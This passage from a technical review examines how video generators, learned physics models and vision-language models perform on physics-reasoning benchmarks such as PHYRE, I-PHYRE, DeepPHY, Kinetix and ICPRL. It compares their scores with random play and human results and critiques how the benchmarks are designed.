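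Impacts remained difficult. Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan2.2 on hanging objects, double pendulums and a block that rocks on the floor. The block should lose some speed each time it hits the floor, but the generated block lost only about 31 per cent of the correct amount. The law governing a pendulum affects every frame, whereas an impact is brief, so training provides much less evidence about it. PHYRE's solutions depend on chains of such brief events.

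### When the training data favour another rule

A network that has learned several physical rules may also apply the wrong one. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, built a test called TailWorld in which objects look the same but differ in bounciness, relative mass, or both. A network is first given a demonstration that reveals how the objects behave in a collision, and then has to predict what will happen from a different starting position. The rule and the starting position each appeared in training, but never together.

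Some rules were up to 16 times as common in training as others. For each test, the researchers simulated one future under the rule shown in the demonstration and another under a common rule. In their example of a rare collision, a learned motion model called MaNGO predicted a path closer to the common rule's future than to the demonstrated rule's. Kang and colleagues' generators similarly drifted towards familiar speeds, but here the bias comes from how often a rule occurs.

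The researchers' own method, RIFT, starts from the same constant-velocity terms as the equation for orbits and learns a correction:

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ − pₙ₋₁ + b + Az

Here p stands for the objects' positions, b and A depend on the current scene, and z is a short list of numbers that represents the rule. RIFT finds the z that best fits the demonstration and keeps it fixed while predicting the new scene. A separate setting controls how heavily RIFT weights common rules. In two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.090 metres, compared with 0.177 for MaNGO, the next best method.

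The video generators Cosmos-Predict2.5 and a smaller version of Wan2.2 had errors of 0.44 and 0.47 metres. Xiao and colleagues did not train them on these scenes, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could learn. RIFT also has the advantage of working with positions instead of pixels. Its results show that separating the rule from the scene helps a network apply the rule from a new starting position, and that the builders can design part of this separation themselves and let the network learn the details from data.

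### Ready-made generators on physics tests

Most people use video generators without further training on a particular kind of motion. Physics-IQ tests them this way by comparing their output with films of 66 real experiments. The scores depend heavily on details of the test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) corrected problems that affected 57.6 per cent of Physics-IQ's samples, including unclear prompts and irrelevant movement in the films. In one case, a generator that was supposed to show a motionless rubber duck added a hand that touched it. After the corrections, Wan2.2 fell from first to third among six generators, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Physics-IQ also cannot control what the generators trained on, so a high score may reflect familiar scenes.

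In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks by measuring physical quantities directly. For a falling ball, a program checks whether the distance grows with the square of the time. These measurements make up 85 per cent of the score, and the rest depends on whether the objects and events remain clear and continuous. The tests were run in October 2026. Artificial videos that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5 out of 100 on the physical measurements, so the program can recognise correct motion.

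| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Wan2.2 | CogVideoX1.5 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 96.5 |
| Falling height of successive bounces | 90.8 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 3.8 | 57.2 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| Path of a thrown object | 29.1 | 39.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
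| All 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 38.9 |

Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, both from 2026, are well ahead of the older generators overall. Only these two correctly showed two charged spheres settling apart, scoring above 97 while no other generator scored more than 15. Every generator did well on the connected vessels, where the water only has to settle at a level that looks right. But the newest generators did little better than the older ones on free fall. Every free-fall video passed the continuity check, which alone contributes at least 12 points, so the physical measurements averaged at most about 17 out of 100.

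The Wan2.2 model scored 22.7 on free fall, but the same model tracked a swinging lamp to within a pixel after training on a few thousand videos. Its low score therefore reflects what it learned from general footage more than a limit on what it can learn. Without such training, none of the eight generators scored above 35 on free fall or on collisions of equal masses, and falls and collisions make up nearly all of the physics in PHYRE.

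## General vision-language models on PHYRE and I-PHYRE

The networks described so far learned physics from simulated scenes or video. A vision-language model (VLM) is a large model trained on images and text that answers in text. It learns much of its physics from written explanations, worked problems and equations. It could in principle reason about a new puzzle in words, like the chain of rules for the ledge and the cup, without practising on similar puzzles first. Researchers have tested this on PHYRE and a related set of games called I-PHYRE. These tests are zero-shot, which means the model has had no training on that kind of task.

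### Removing blocks at the right moment

PHYRE lets a solver act only once, before anything moves. *I-PHYRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced 40 games in which timing also matters. The player can only remove grey blocks, and must get every red ball into a hole within 15 seconds. Black blocks stay fixed, blue blocks move under gravity or when something hits them, and some games add springs or rigid sticks.

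In one game, a red ball rests on a grey block, with another grey block to its right. If the player removes the lower block first, the ball drops straight down and misses the hole. If the player removes the right-hand block first, the ball moves down to the right, and the player must then remove the lower block at the right moment for the ball to fall into the hole. Qualitative reasoning can give the correct order, but the timing usually requires more precise reasoning.

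The games fall into four groups of ten:

- **Basic:** each game uses one idea, such as a support, a pendulum or a seesaw.
- **Noisy:** the basic games with extra grey blocks as distractions.
- **Compositional:** games that chain or merge two ideas from the basic group.
- **Multi-ball:** games with at least two balls, which all have to reach the hole.

Li and colleagues trained 11 agents on the basic games using standard reinforcement learning methods, then tested them on the other 30 games without further training. The agents received the objects' positions and sizes as numbers, so they did not have to interpret a picture. The best agent used PPO, a policy learner that had failed on PHYRE, to choose all the removal times in advance. The table compares it with 46 people, who had up to five attempts at each game. The success rates for PPO and random play are inferred from the rewards that Li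 and colleagues list for each game.

| Player | Basic (%) | Noisy (%) | Compositional (%) | Multi-ball (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 90 | 83 | 83 |
| PPO, planning in advance | 90 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Random | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

PPO did well in games with distractions but badly in those with new combinations, and in the multi-ball games it did no better than random play. Another test used ten new games that differed from the basic ones only in positions and angles. PPO's average reward fell by the equivalent of about one game in ten, and another agent's did not fall. Generalising within a template was again much easier than generalising beyond it.

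In about half of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent removed the blocks in the right order but at the wrong time. Timing caused all the failures in the basic games. In the compositional games, which combine familiar ideas, the agents struggled mainly with the order, the qualitative part of the problem.

Li and colleagues also gave the games to GPT-4 as a list of coordinates, without pictures. Its average rewards suggest that it solved about a tenth of the games in three of the groups and none of the compositional games.

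### PHYRE as a choice of 125 actions

Researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutes introduced a much larger test of this kind, *DeepPHY*, in August 2025. It covers PHYRE, I-PHYRE, Angry Birds, the phone game Cut the Rope, a billiards simulator called Pooltool, and Kinetix, in which the player controls simulated machines. The paper reports 17 models, but its results list 16 and a random player. None of the models was deliberately trained on the puzzles, although their makers do not disclose all the training data.

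The researchers considered VLMs too unreliable at giving exact coordinates in text, so they replaced PHYRE's continuous actions with a small set of discrete ones. They drew a five-by-five grid of numbered cells over the scene. The model picks a cell and one of five ball sizes, ranging from about 1/128 to 1/8 of the picture's width, and the ball appears at the centre of the cell. This leaves 125 possible actions instead of about a million.

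The test used 1,000 one-ball tasks from PHYRE's within-template and cross-template test sets. The distinction between these sets does not apply, because the researchers did not train the models on any template. For each task, the model received the instructions, the plain picture and the picture with the grid. It had to reply with a cell number and a size, without explanation.

A model that failed could try again, up to ten attempts in all. It was reminded of the cell and size it had chosen, told that this had failed, and shown a still frame from the run, apparently the last frame. After an invalid placement, the model was told only that it was invalid. The instructions then asked it to analyse its mistakes and propose an action it had not tried.

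A still frame shows where the objects ended up but not how they got there. If the green ball is lying beside the cup, it may have flown over the cup or hit the rim and bounced back. These need different corrections but can't be distinguished from the frame. The instructions also said that the green ball must touch its target but omitted PHYRE's rule that the contact must last three seconds, so a model could choose an action that produces only a brief touch, which the simulator counts as a failure.

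### Success over ten attempts

The table gives the percentage of PHYRE tasks that some of the models solved. In the last column, each model also had to predict what its action would do.

| Model | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 10, with a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.9 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
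| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Random | 1.1 | 4.4 | 7.6 | not applicable |
| o4-mini | 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude 4.0 Opus | 1.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

OpenAI's o3 was the best model, with about three times the random player's score. Thirteen of the 16 models beat random play within ten attempts when they did not have to make a prediction, though many only narrowly. Claude 4.0 Sonnet solved a third as many tasks as the random player. A model with no understanding of physics should still do about as well as random play, so this score suggests that Claude often chose invalid placements or repeated itself.

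*DeepPHY* attributes the slow improvement over ten attempts to poor use of feedback. The figures for o3 largely support this. If o3 had made ten unrelated attempts, each with its first-attempt success rate of 2.87 per cent, it would have solved

1 − (1 − 0.0287)¹⁰ ≈ 25 per cent

of the tasks, slightly more than it did. This calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, however. In practice the easier ones are solved first, so later attempts have a lower chance of success even if the player is learning something.

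Comparing o3 with the random player on the tasks each had not yet solved partly corrects for this. The random player's success rate on its remaining tasks fell from 1.1 per cent at the first attempt to 0.6 per cent at the tenth. The rate for o3 rose from 2.9 per cent at the first attempt to 4.1 per cent at the second, then fell to 1.9 per cent at the tenth. Its rate was therefore less than three times the random player's at first, then nearly five times, and later about three times. Seeing one failure may have helped o3 a little, but there is no sign that it learned more from later failures.

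### What the coarse grid leaves out

The grid may also have made some tasks impossible. A PHYRE scene is 256 pixels wide, so each cell is about 51 pixels across, and a working position can be up to 25 pixels from the nearest cell centre both horizontally and vertically. In the ledge puzzle, even if a model correctly predicts that the extra ball has to land on the upper left of the green ball, there may be no cell centre above that spot. PHYRE's designers checked that tasks had solutions when the ball could go anywhere, but this does not guarantee that any of the 125 fixed placements works.

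*DeepPHY* does not report what share of the tasks can be solved on its grid. The share is at least 33.5 per cent, because o3 solved that many at least once over what appear to be five runs of up to ten attempts each. If the true share is close to that, o3's score of 23.1 per cent within ten attempts is most of what any player could have achieved, but it is a poor score if nearly every task is solvable.

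The random player's results suggest that few actions on the grid solve a given task. If it chose evenly among all 125 actions, its first-attempt success rate of 1.1 per cent means that a task has about 1.4 working actions on average. Some tasks must have several, so others have one or none. The researchers could have found the number for each task by running every action on every task. That would take 125,000 simulations, only slightly more than Bakhtin and colleagues ran for each of the DQN's training tasks.

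Random placement on the grid solved about the same share of tasks within ten attempts as in the original PHYRE results, so the smaller set of placements did not make guessing easier. The 2019 DQN scored 34.5 per cent on unfamiliar templates, well above o3, but it had been trained on PHYRE and could choose placements much more precisely. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it understood new scenes better.

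### Higher scores on I-PHYRE

The same models did far better on I-PHYRE, where they saw a picture with the removable blocks numbered. They planned every removal in advance and had ten attempts at each game. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Player | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.2 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude 4.0 Opus | 33.3 | 60.0 | 71.7 |
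| Random | 20.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

*DeepPHY* interprets these results as evidence that leading models can plan over time and follow chains of cause and effect. Some of the success comes from the games being easier to solve by accident. Random play solved 62.5 per cent of them within ten attempts, beating 11 of the 16 models. Over three runs of ten attempts, it solved 82.5 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for o3. Relative to chance, o3 did better on PHYRE, where its score within ten attempts was three times the random score, compared with 1.3 times on I-PHYRE.

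The first attempt is more informative, because random play has had fewer chances to succeed. On that attempt, o3 solved nearly twice as many games as the random player. Within five attempts, o3 solved 75 per cent of the games, while people in the original study solved about 87 per cent. With only 40 games, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

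The form of the answer probably explains much of the remaining contrast. In I-PHYRE, the model chooses which of at most six numbered blocks to remove and when. It can name the right block without judging its exact position, and in some games the timing allows a margin of error. In PHYRE, the model has to work out where in empty space to put the ball, match that position to a cell and choose a suitable size, and an error in any of these usually causes a failure.

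### Describing an outcome and causing it

Most models scored lower when asked to predict the outcome of their action. On PHYRE, the ten-attempt score rose for four models and fell for the other 12. On I-PHYRE, three models improved and 13 got worse, with o3 falling from 81.7 to 76.7 per cent. Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Claude 4.0 Opus gained the most on PHYRE, but they had scored below chance without a prediction. Describing the scene may have helped them avoid invalid or repeated placements, so their gains may not reflect better physical reasoning.

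The researchers conclude that VLMs have a "descriptive" understanding of physics that they cannot use to control objects. In their main example, from Kinetix, Claude 4.0 Sonnet predicted that a robotic arm would swing to the right, unfold and move towards a green object. It then sent the same motor commands on the first and fifth attempts, and had changed only one of the six numbers by the twelfth. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a machine closer to its target, then repeated the command without allowing for the speed the machine had gained, and the machine hit an obstacle.

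These examples show a failure of control, but they are weak evidence that the descriptions were any better. "The arm will move towards the green object" mostly restates the goal, and a model can write this without predicting what its motors will do. *DeepPHY*'s main measures all count solved tasks or the attempts needed, so they do not show how often the predictions were correct. If many were wrong, the models lacked predictive ability as well as control, much like the forward models that had failed to help on unfamiliar PHYRE templates.

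Poor localisation could produce the same scores. A model's plan might correctly put the ball above the left side of the green one, but its answer might name the wrong cell. The results do not distinguish this error from a wrong plan, because nobody tested whether the models could name the cell containing a given object. The researchers ran Kinetix with and without labels on the movable parts, which provides a partial check. Labels often helped in the simplest puzzles but not in the harder ones, so recognising the parts cannot have been the only difficulty.

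The required answer format may also have lowered some models' scores. Models had to reply with only one cell and one size, so only those that reason privately before answering could write out a chain of reasoning. The two best models on PHYRE, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do this, but so does o4-mini, which scored no better than chance.

A high score on Pooltool can be misleading. The player has to pot the 9-ball, and every shot must hit the lowest-numbered ball first. The researchers' program aims each shot directly at that ball, so the model chooses only one of three speeds and one of nine places to strike the cue ball. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all 100 trials, against 48 per cent for random play, but it repeated a shot that happened to work in a simulator that returned the same result each time. The 100 trials therefore gave little more information than one. However, the overview in the version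 of *DeepPHY* published at the AAAI conference in 2026 lists the best Pooltool result as 72.5 per cent.

### Inferring an altered law from examples

A model that had only memorised the usual physical laws, even one that could describe them perfectly, would fail if the laws changed. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested whether VLMs can work out a new law from a few demonstrations. The InPhyRe benchmark consists of computer-generated videos of colliding cubes, cylinders and spheres. The model sees the first frame of a video and answers a multiple-choice question, usually with four options, about what a collision will do.

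Some videos follow normal physics, while others break it in a consistent way. In one case, a moving object hits another of equal mass and continues at the same speed, instead of stopping and transferring its motion to the second object. In another, only red objects can pass through others. Before the question, the model receives up to three example videos that follow the same law, with or without their own questions and answers.

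Without examples, the 13 openly available models averaged between 23 and 71 per cent on normal collisions. Given three examples with answers, several came close to 100 per cent. Most did worse on altered collisions than on normal ones, but some still scored well. Qwen2-VL exceeded 90 per cent in nearly every altered case.

That success depended on the written answers. When Sreekumar and Boddeti provided the videos without questions and answers, almost every model's score fell, in some cases nearly to zero. When they kept the questions and answers but replaced the videos with unrelated ones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87 per cent of the combinations of model and law. A model can get the right answer by noticing that every example ends with "no change in velocity", without inferring anything from the motion.

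The cases with red objects are harder to solve by copying, because the examples include objects that follow each of the two laws and the model has to connect the law with the colour. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested five GPT and Gemini models with two examples each. Gemini 2 Flash scored 98 per cent when objects bounced off a wall in an impossible way, but 16 and 11 per cent in the two cases with red objects. Both scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have kept applying the normal law.

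This resembles the failures in NovPhy and TailWorld, where agents and networks also kept to familiar rules. The models in InPhyRe are fairly small or lighter versions of larger ones, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### Newer models on billiards and dominoes

Models have improved quickly since these tests, and *DeepPHY*'s figures describe only models from mid-2025 and earlier. No PHYRE scores seem to be available for the general models released in 2026, leaving aside ICPRL, a project that trained VLMs on such puzzles. Two tests from 2026 cover similar physics, but both are passive.

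*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed models a picture of a billiard table with seven numbered balls, an arrow for the cue ball's direction and a number for its speed. The instructions supplied the formula for friction. Models had to predict which balls and walls the cue ball would hit, and where every ball would be after one to five seconds. A predicted position counted as correct if it was within one ball's radius of the true one.

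| Model | Ball collisions (%) | Wall collisions (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 78.0 | not quoted | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.7 | 87.4 | 57.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did well on final positions but scored only 16 and 20 per cent respectively on ball collisions. GPT-5.4 gave the correct position after one second for 81 per cent of the balls. Many of these answers may have required no prediction, because the cue ball hits no other ball in about half the scenes. The other six balls then stay where they are, and a model can read their positions from the picture. If many answers were obtained this way, the result is good evidence of the ability to locate objects, which may have been weak in the earlier PHYRE test, but poor evidence of physical reasoning.

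Wang and colleagues suggest that when uncertain, models tend to predict that nothing will happen, which they call "stasis bias". This cannot fully explain the low collision scores, because a model that always predicted no collision should be right in about half of the scenes, well above 16 per cent. GPT-5.4-Pro, a version of GPT-5.4 that reasons for longer, scored 78 per cent on the same questions, so the weaker version needed more reasoning during the test, not different training, to do much better. There is no human score for comparison.

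*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested longer chains of events. Each picture shows several people standing among ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. The model has to say which people the moving objects will hit after someone pushes a ball. The scenes come in pairs that differ only in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, by one to three small steps. That difference decides whether one particular person is hit.

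Four Claude models tested on all 854 scenes were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time about people whose fate was the same in both scenes of a pair. They were right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time about the person whose fate changed, where giving the same answer for both scenes would score 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 75 per cent for that person. They got both scenes completely right in about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 16 per cent or less for the Claude models.

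Ferrara then gave the models different kinds of help. The table shows how often three Claude models were right about the deciding person on a smaller set of 124 scenes.

| Help given | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (%) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 58 | 57 |
| The step that decides the outcome | 65 | 73 | 59 |
| The calculation and the quantities it needs | 91 | 86 | 82 |

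Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text raised the unaided scores by at most six points, so misreading the picture was not the main reason these models failed. They usually needed someone to set up the calculation. The last kind of help also included speeds and thresholds that a still picture does not show, so part of the improvement came from new information.

The models could often apply a physical quantity once they had it, but they did not reliably work out which quantity mattered or calculate it themselves. Their difficulty was therefore more specific than a gap between describing physics and using it. PHYRE is difficult in a similar way, because a VLM answering from a still picture has to estimate in advance the small differences that decide whether a placement works.

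## Training on some physics puzzles and testing on different ones

Training on more templates helped Kang and colleagues' video generators with new combinations of objects, and variety might also help networks that have to act. Researchers have trained such networks on millions of random machines, on two sets of puzzles with many attempts at each, and on about a thousand video games. A network that then does better on new puzzles may have learned more about how objects move, or it may have picked up a habit that helps in almost any puzzle, such as not repeating an action that has just failed.

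### Random machines by the million

While PHYRE has 50 puzzle designs, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used a program to generate tens of millions of two-dimensional tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Unlike a PHYRE solver, the agent acts throughout each task by running the motors and thrusters.

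The generator adds shapes at random and discards any level that solves itself when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and others are too easy to teach anything. To find useful ones, the training program lets the agent try 12,288 random levels and measures its success rate p on each. It then trains on the 1,024 levels with the highest "learnability", defined as

p(1 − p)

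This score is 0 for a level the agent always or never solves, and is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The program repeats the selection as the agent improves. Selection mattered a great deal for the largest levels, where an agent trained on unselected levels did worse than one that acted at random.

The agent learned by PPO over 5 billion simulation steps. Its input listed the exact position, velocity, mass and friction of every shape, so it didn't have to infer them from images, and nothing relevant was hidden from it. As with interaction networks, the designers built in part of the structure by making the network treat this input as a set of objects and compare them with one another. A network that received the same facts as one long list did significantly worse, probably because it had to learn that the order of the objects doesn't matter.

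### Hand-made levels as a test

Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 hand-designed levels, including a catapult, a pinball table and versions of well-known walking and landing tasks. The agent solved most of the small levels without having trained on them, but fewer of the medium ones. On the large levels, which can have six joints compared with one in a small level, it improved slowly and unevenly during training. The researchers suspect that random levels with more parts are more often impossible, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

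The test levels had new designs but used familiar parts and physical laws. Matthews and colleagues note that their generator could in principle have produced all of them. The test is still demanding, because a random generator would hardly ever assemble a working pinball table.

A separate experiment shows more clearly what the agent had learned. The researchers placed a machine in the middle of a scene and a blue target out of reach near the ceiling, so the best the agent could do was move the machine directly underneath it. It did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, and somewhat less well with a jointed snake. With 2,000 random three-part machines, the final position still tended to follow the target, though less closely. To steer an unfamiliar machine at all, the agent has to choose motor directions that suit how its parts are connected, and no fixed list of commands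 would work for every machine.

This is fairly good evidence that some physical knowledge carried over. The network has no memory of earlier attempts, or even of earlier moments in the same attempt, so it cannot have succeeded by learning from its failures. But it acts many times per attempt and sees the new state each time, so it can correct a bad move, whereas a PHYRE solver has to get the whole chain of collisions right in advance. Training also gave the Kinetix agent a small reward for every move that brought the green shape closer to the blue one, so part of what it learned may simply be to head for the target.

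### A better starting point for further training

Some large levels were too hard for the general agent, which had trained on medium levels, but became solvable after a little more training. The researchers trained a separate copy of the agent further on each large level and, for comparison, trained other agents on the same levels from scratch. The copies usually learned faster, and they mastered hard versions of a hopping and a walking task that the agents trained from scratch couldn't complete consistently. On one level with large obstacles, the copy learned more slowly than the agent trained from scratch.

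The clearest case is Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps, because backing away reduced its reward. A general agent that had never seen the level succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Further training reinforced these successes, and the agent soon solved the level reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that general training rarely overcame such a failure, doing so on only two of the 74 levels.

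### Learning from failed attempts

The Kinetix agent starts each attempt afresh, whereas a person who sees the ball fly over the cup pushes it more gently next time. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, tried to teach a vision-language model to learn from its failures in this way. Many of them had also worked on *DeepPHY*, which found that such models gained little from repeated attempts. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with about 3 and 7 billion weights on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, and tested them on the other four games in the collection.

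The system has two separately trained parts. One, the policy, takes the current picture and a written record of the failed attempts so far, and proposes an action. The researchers first trained it to imitate sessions in which stronger models had solved a puzzle, typically after five to ten attempts. They then trained it further on the successes and failures of its own play.

In this second stage, each turn earns credit for later success. If rₗ is 1 when turn l succeeds and 0 otherwise, the return for turn k is

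Rₖ = rₖ + 0.95 rₖ₊₁ + 0.95² rₖ₊₂ + …

Each PHYRE attempt is a single placement, so we can treat it as one turn. If the third attempt succeeds, the returns for the three attempts are about 0.90, 0.95 and 1. Training compares each return with the average for the same turn in other sessions and makes responses with above-average returns more likely. It can therefore reinforce a failed placement that helps the model find the answer.

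The other part estimates whether an action will succeed. To train it, Xu and colleagues used a program to find the successful actions for each task and sampled an equal number of varied failures. They gave a large vision-language model five frames from each run, and it wrote a description of the chain of events, which people checked and corrected. The trained predictor takes only the starting picture and the proposed action, and produces a description and a probability of success.

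At test time a search combines the two parts:

1. The policy proposes 32 actions, some of which may be the same. The share of proposals that name action a is P(a).
2. In each of up to 32 rounds, the search picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + 1.5 P(a)√N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the action's average score so far, n(a) is how often the search has scored it, and N is the total number of scorings.
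3. The predictor scores the chosen action. For PHYRE, three quarters of the score is the action's own probability of success and one quarter is the average for 12 slightly different placements.
4. When the rounds are over, the system carries out the action with the highest average score.

Xu and colleagues call the predictor a world model, but the search uses only the probability of success it predicts, not its description of events. The method therefore resembles the 2019 DQN, which also ranked placements by their estimated chance of working. The main difference is that the candidates now come from a policy that is given a record of earlier failures.

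### New tasks from the two training sets

The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved on PHYRE and I-PHYRE. The ICPRL rows are for the larger model. For PHYRE, the researchers retested all the models with 64 grid cells and eight ball sizes, which makes 512 possible actions, compared with 125 in *DeepPHY*.

| Player | PHYRE, first attempt | PHYRE, within 10 | I-PHYRE, first attempt | I-PHYRE, within 10 |
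|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.7 | 10.1 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| o3, no puzzle training | 3.0 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 86.7 |
| ICPRL, policy alone | 14.6 | 43.2 | 13.3 | 90.0 |
| ICPRL, policy and predictor | 14.9 | 45.6 | 13.1 | 93.3 |

The PHYRE score within ten attempts rose from 10.1 to 45.6 per cent with training. Success on the first attempt also rose, to about ten times the random rate. A habit of learning from failures cannot explain this second gain, because no failures come before the first attempt, so the policy must have learned something about which placements work.

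It is unclear how far this knowledge reaches, because Xu and colleagues describe the PHYRE test tasks as held out but do not say whether they held out whole templates or only some tasks from each one. The DQN solved 81 per cent of tasks within ten attempts on familiar templates and 35 per cent on unfamiliar ones, so a score of 45.6 would be modest on familiar templates but good on unfamiliar ones. The result therefore shows only that the model can solve new tasks, possibly from familiar templates.

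On I-PHYRE, the trained model solved 13 per cent of the games on its first attempt, which is worse than random play, but 93 per cent within ten attempts. The untrained Qwen solved 32 per cent on its first attempt and no more in the next nine. Most of the improvement from training therefore came from what the model did after failing.

The I-PHYRE result may involve new combinations of familiar ideas. Most scores for policies without a predictor are multiples of 1/90, which would fit three runs over 30 games. The original study also trained its agents on the basic games and then tested them on 30 games, so Xu and colleagues may have used the same split, though they do not say so. If so, ICPRL solved 28 of the 30 games on average and o3 solved 26 without any training on them.

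### What the record of failures teaches

A further experiment compared two kinds of example session for the imitation stage, with the same number of examples of each. In one kind, a model solved the puzzle only after several attempts. In the other, a program supplied a solution that worked the first time.

| Examples used for imitation | PHYRE, first attempt | PHYRE, within 10 | I-PHYRE, first attempt | I-PHYRE, within 10 |
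|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 13.2 | 29.1 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Solved after several attempts | 3.7 | 36.1 | 12.2 | 50.0 |

Training on examples that included failures made the first attempt worse but improved the final score. On PHYRE, the model trained this way solved 3.7 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt and 27 per cent within four attempts. Four independent attempts at the first-attempt rate would have solved about 14 per cent, so the model's later attempts were much better than its first.

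The model may have used the failures to correct its aim, as Xu and colleagues believe, but imitation could also explain part of the pattern. The example sessions nearly always begin with failures, so a model that copies them will also fail at first. Replacing the record of failures with failures from an unrelated task would help separate these explanations, because only a model that uses the record's content should then do worse.

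Differences of a few points in these results may be unreliable. One trained model's reported PHYRE success rate falls from 41.8 per cent within seven attempts to 40.0 per cent within ten, which is impossible for a cumulative score.

### Four unfamiliar games

Xu and colleagues then tested ICPRL on the four games it had not trained on, without changing any weights. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the Pooltool rates allow up to 15 tries. The third column shows the best of the large commercial models they tested without special training.

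| Game | Random | Qwen, before training | Best commercial model | ICPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooltool | 48.0 | 26.5 | 68.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 71.0 |
| Angry Birds | 17.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) | 47.1 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 26.1 (Claude 4.0 Opus) | 21.2 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 26.9 (o3) | 19.0 |

These games differ from the training puzzles in their scenes, goals and controls, and partly in their physics. For example, Billiards adds spin, and Cut the Rope adds swinging ropes and bubbles. Xu and colleagues conclude that ICPRL acquires each game's physical dynamics during play. The comparison with random play supports a much weaker claim, and the evidence differs between games.

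ICPRL's Pooltool score, which the paper highlights, is more than twice that of o3, but o3 scored only 26 per cent, far below random play. The Qwen model's success rate on the first shot fell from 23.5 per cent before training to 0 per cent with ICPRL.

Pooltool offers only 27 possible shots, so simply varying them can improve a player's results considerably. Suppose the game resets after each try and exactly one of the 27 shots works. A random player would find it within 15 tries 43 per cent of the time, and a player who never repeated a shot would find it 56 per cent of the time. The real game may not be this simple, but in this example the second player gains a sizeable advantage over random play without knowing any physics.

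Angry Birds provides better evidence of transfer. The player gets one shot per bird, which leaves less room for trial and error, and ICPRL passed about 16 of the 34 levels, while random play passed six. In Cut the Rope, ICPRL passed about nine more of the 88 levels than random play did, though Claude 4.0 Opus did better without puzzle training. In Kinetix, ICPRL did slightly worse than random play. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Kinetix requiring fine control over the parts of a machine, whereas the other games mostly involve the paths of whole objects.

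Most of the transfer to the new games came from the policy, and the predictor contributed little. Adding the predictor to the policy raised the success rate by about four points in Cut the Rope, by one or two in Pooltool and Angry Birds, and not at all in Kinetix.

### Training on one puzzle set or both

Xu and colleagues also trained the policy on PHYRE alone and on I-PHYRE alone. The table gives final success rates for the larger model, without the predictor.

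| Tested on | Before training | Trained on PHYRE | Trained on I-PHYRE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 10.1 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 43.2 |
| I-PHYRE | 32.4 | 28.9 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Pooltool | 26.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Angry Birds | 20.6 | 41.2 | 23.5 | 45.6 |
| Cut the Rope | 9.1 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 17.1 |
| Kinetix | 13.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Training on both sets gave the best result in every test. In the four new games, it scored only 1 to 4.5 points higher than training on the better single set, and the model trained on both may have had more examples in total. Two sets also provide very little variety compared with the Kinetix generator.

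Training on PHYRE slightly lowered the score on I-PHYRE, and vice versa. In both sets of puzzles, balls fall, roll and collide under gravity in a two-dimensional scene, so knowledge of these events should be useful in either. The policy seems to have learned mostly how to choose the kind of action each set requires.

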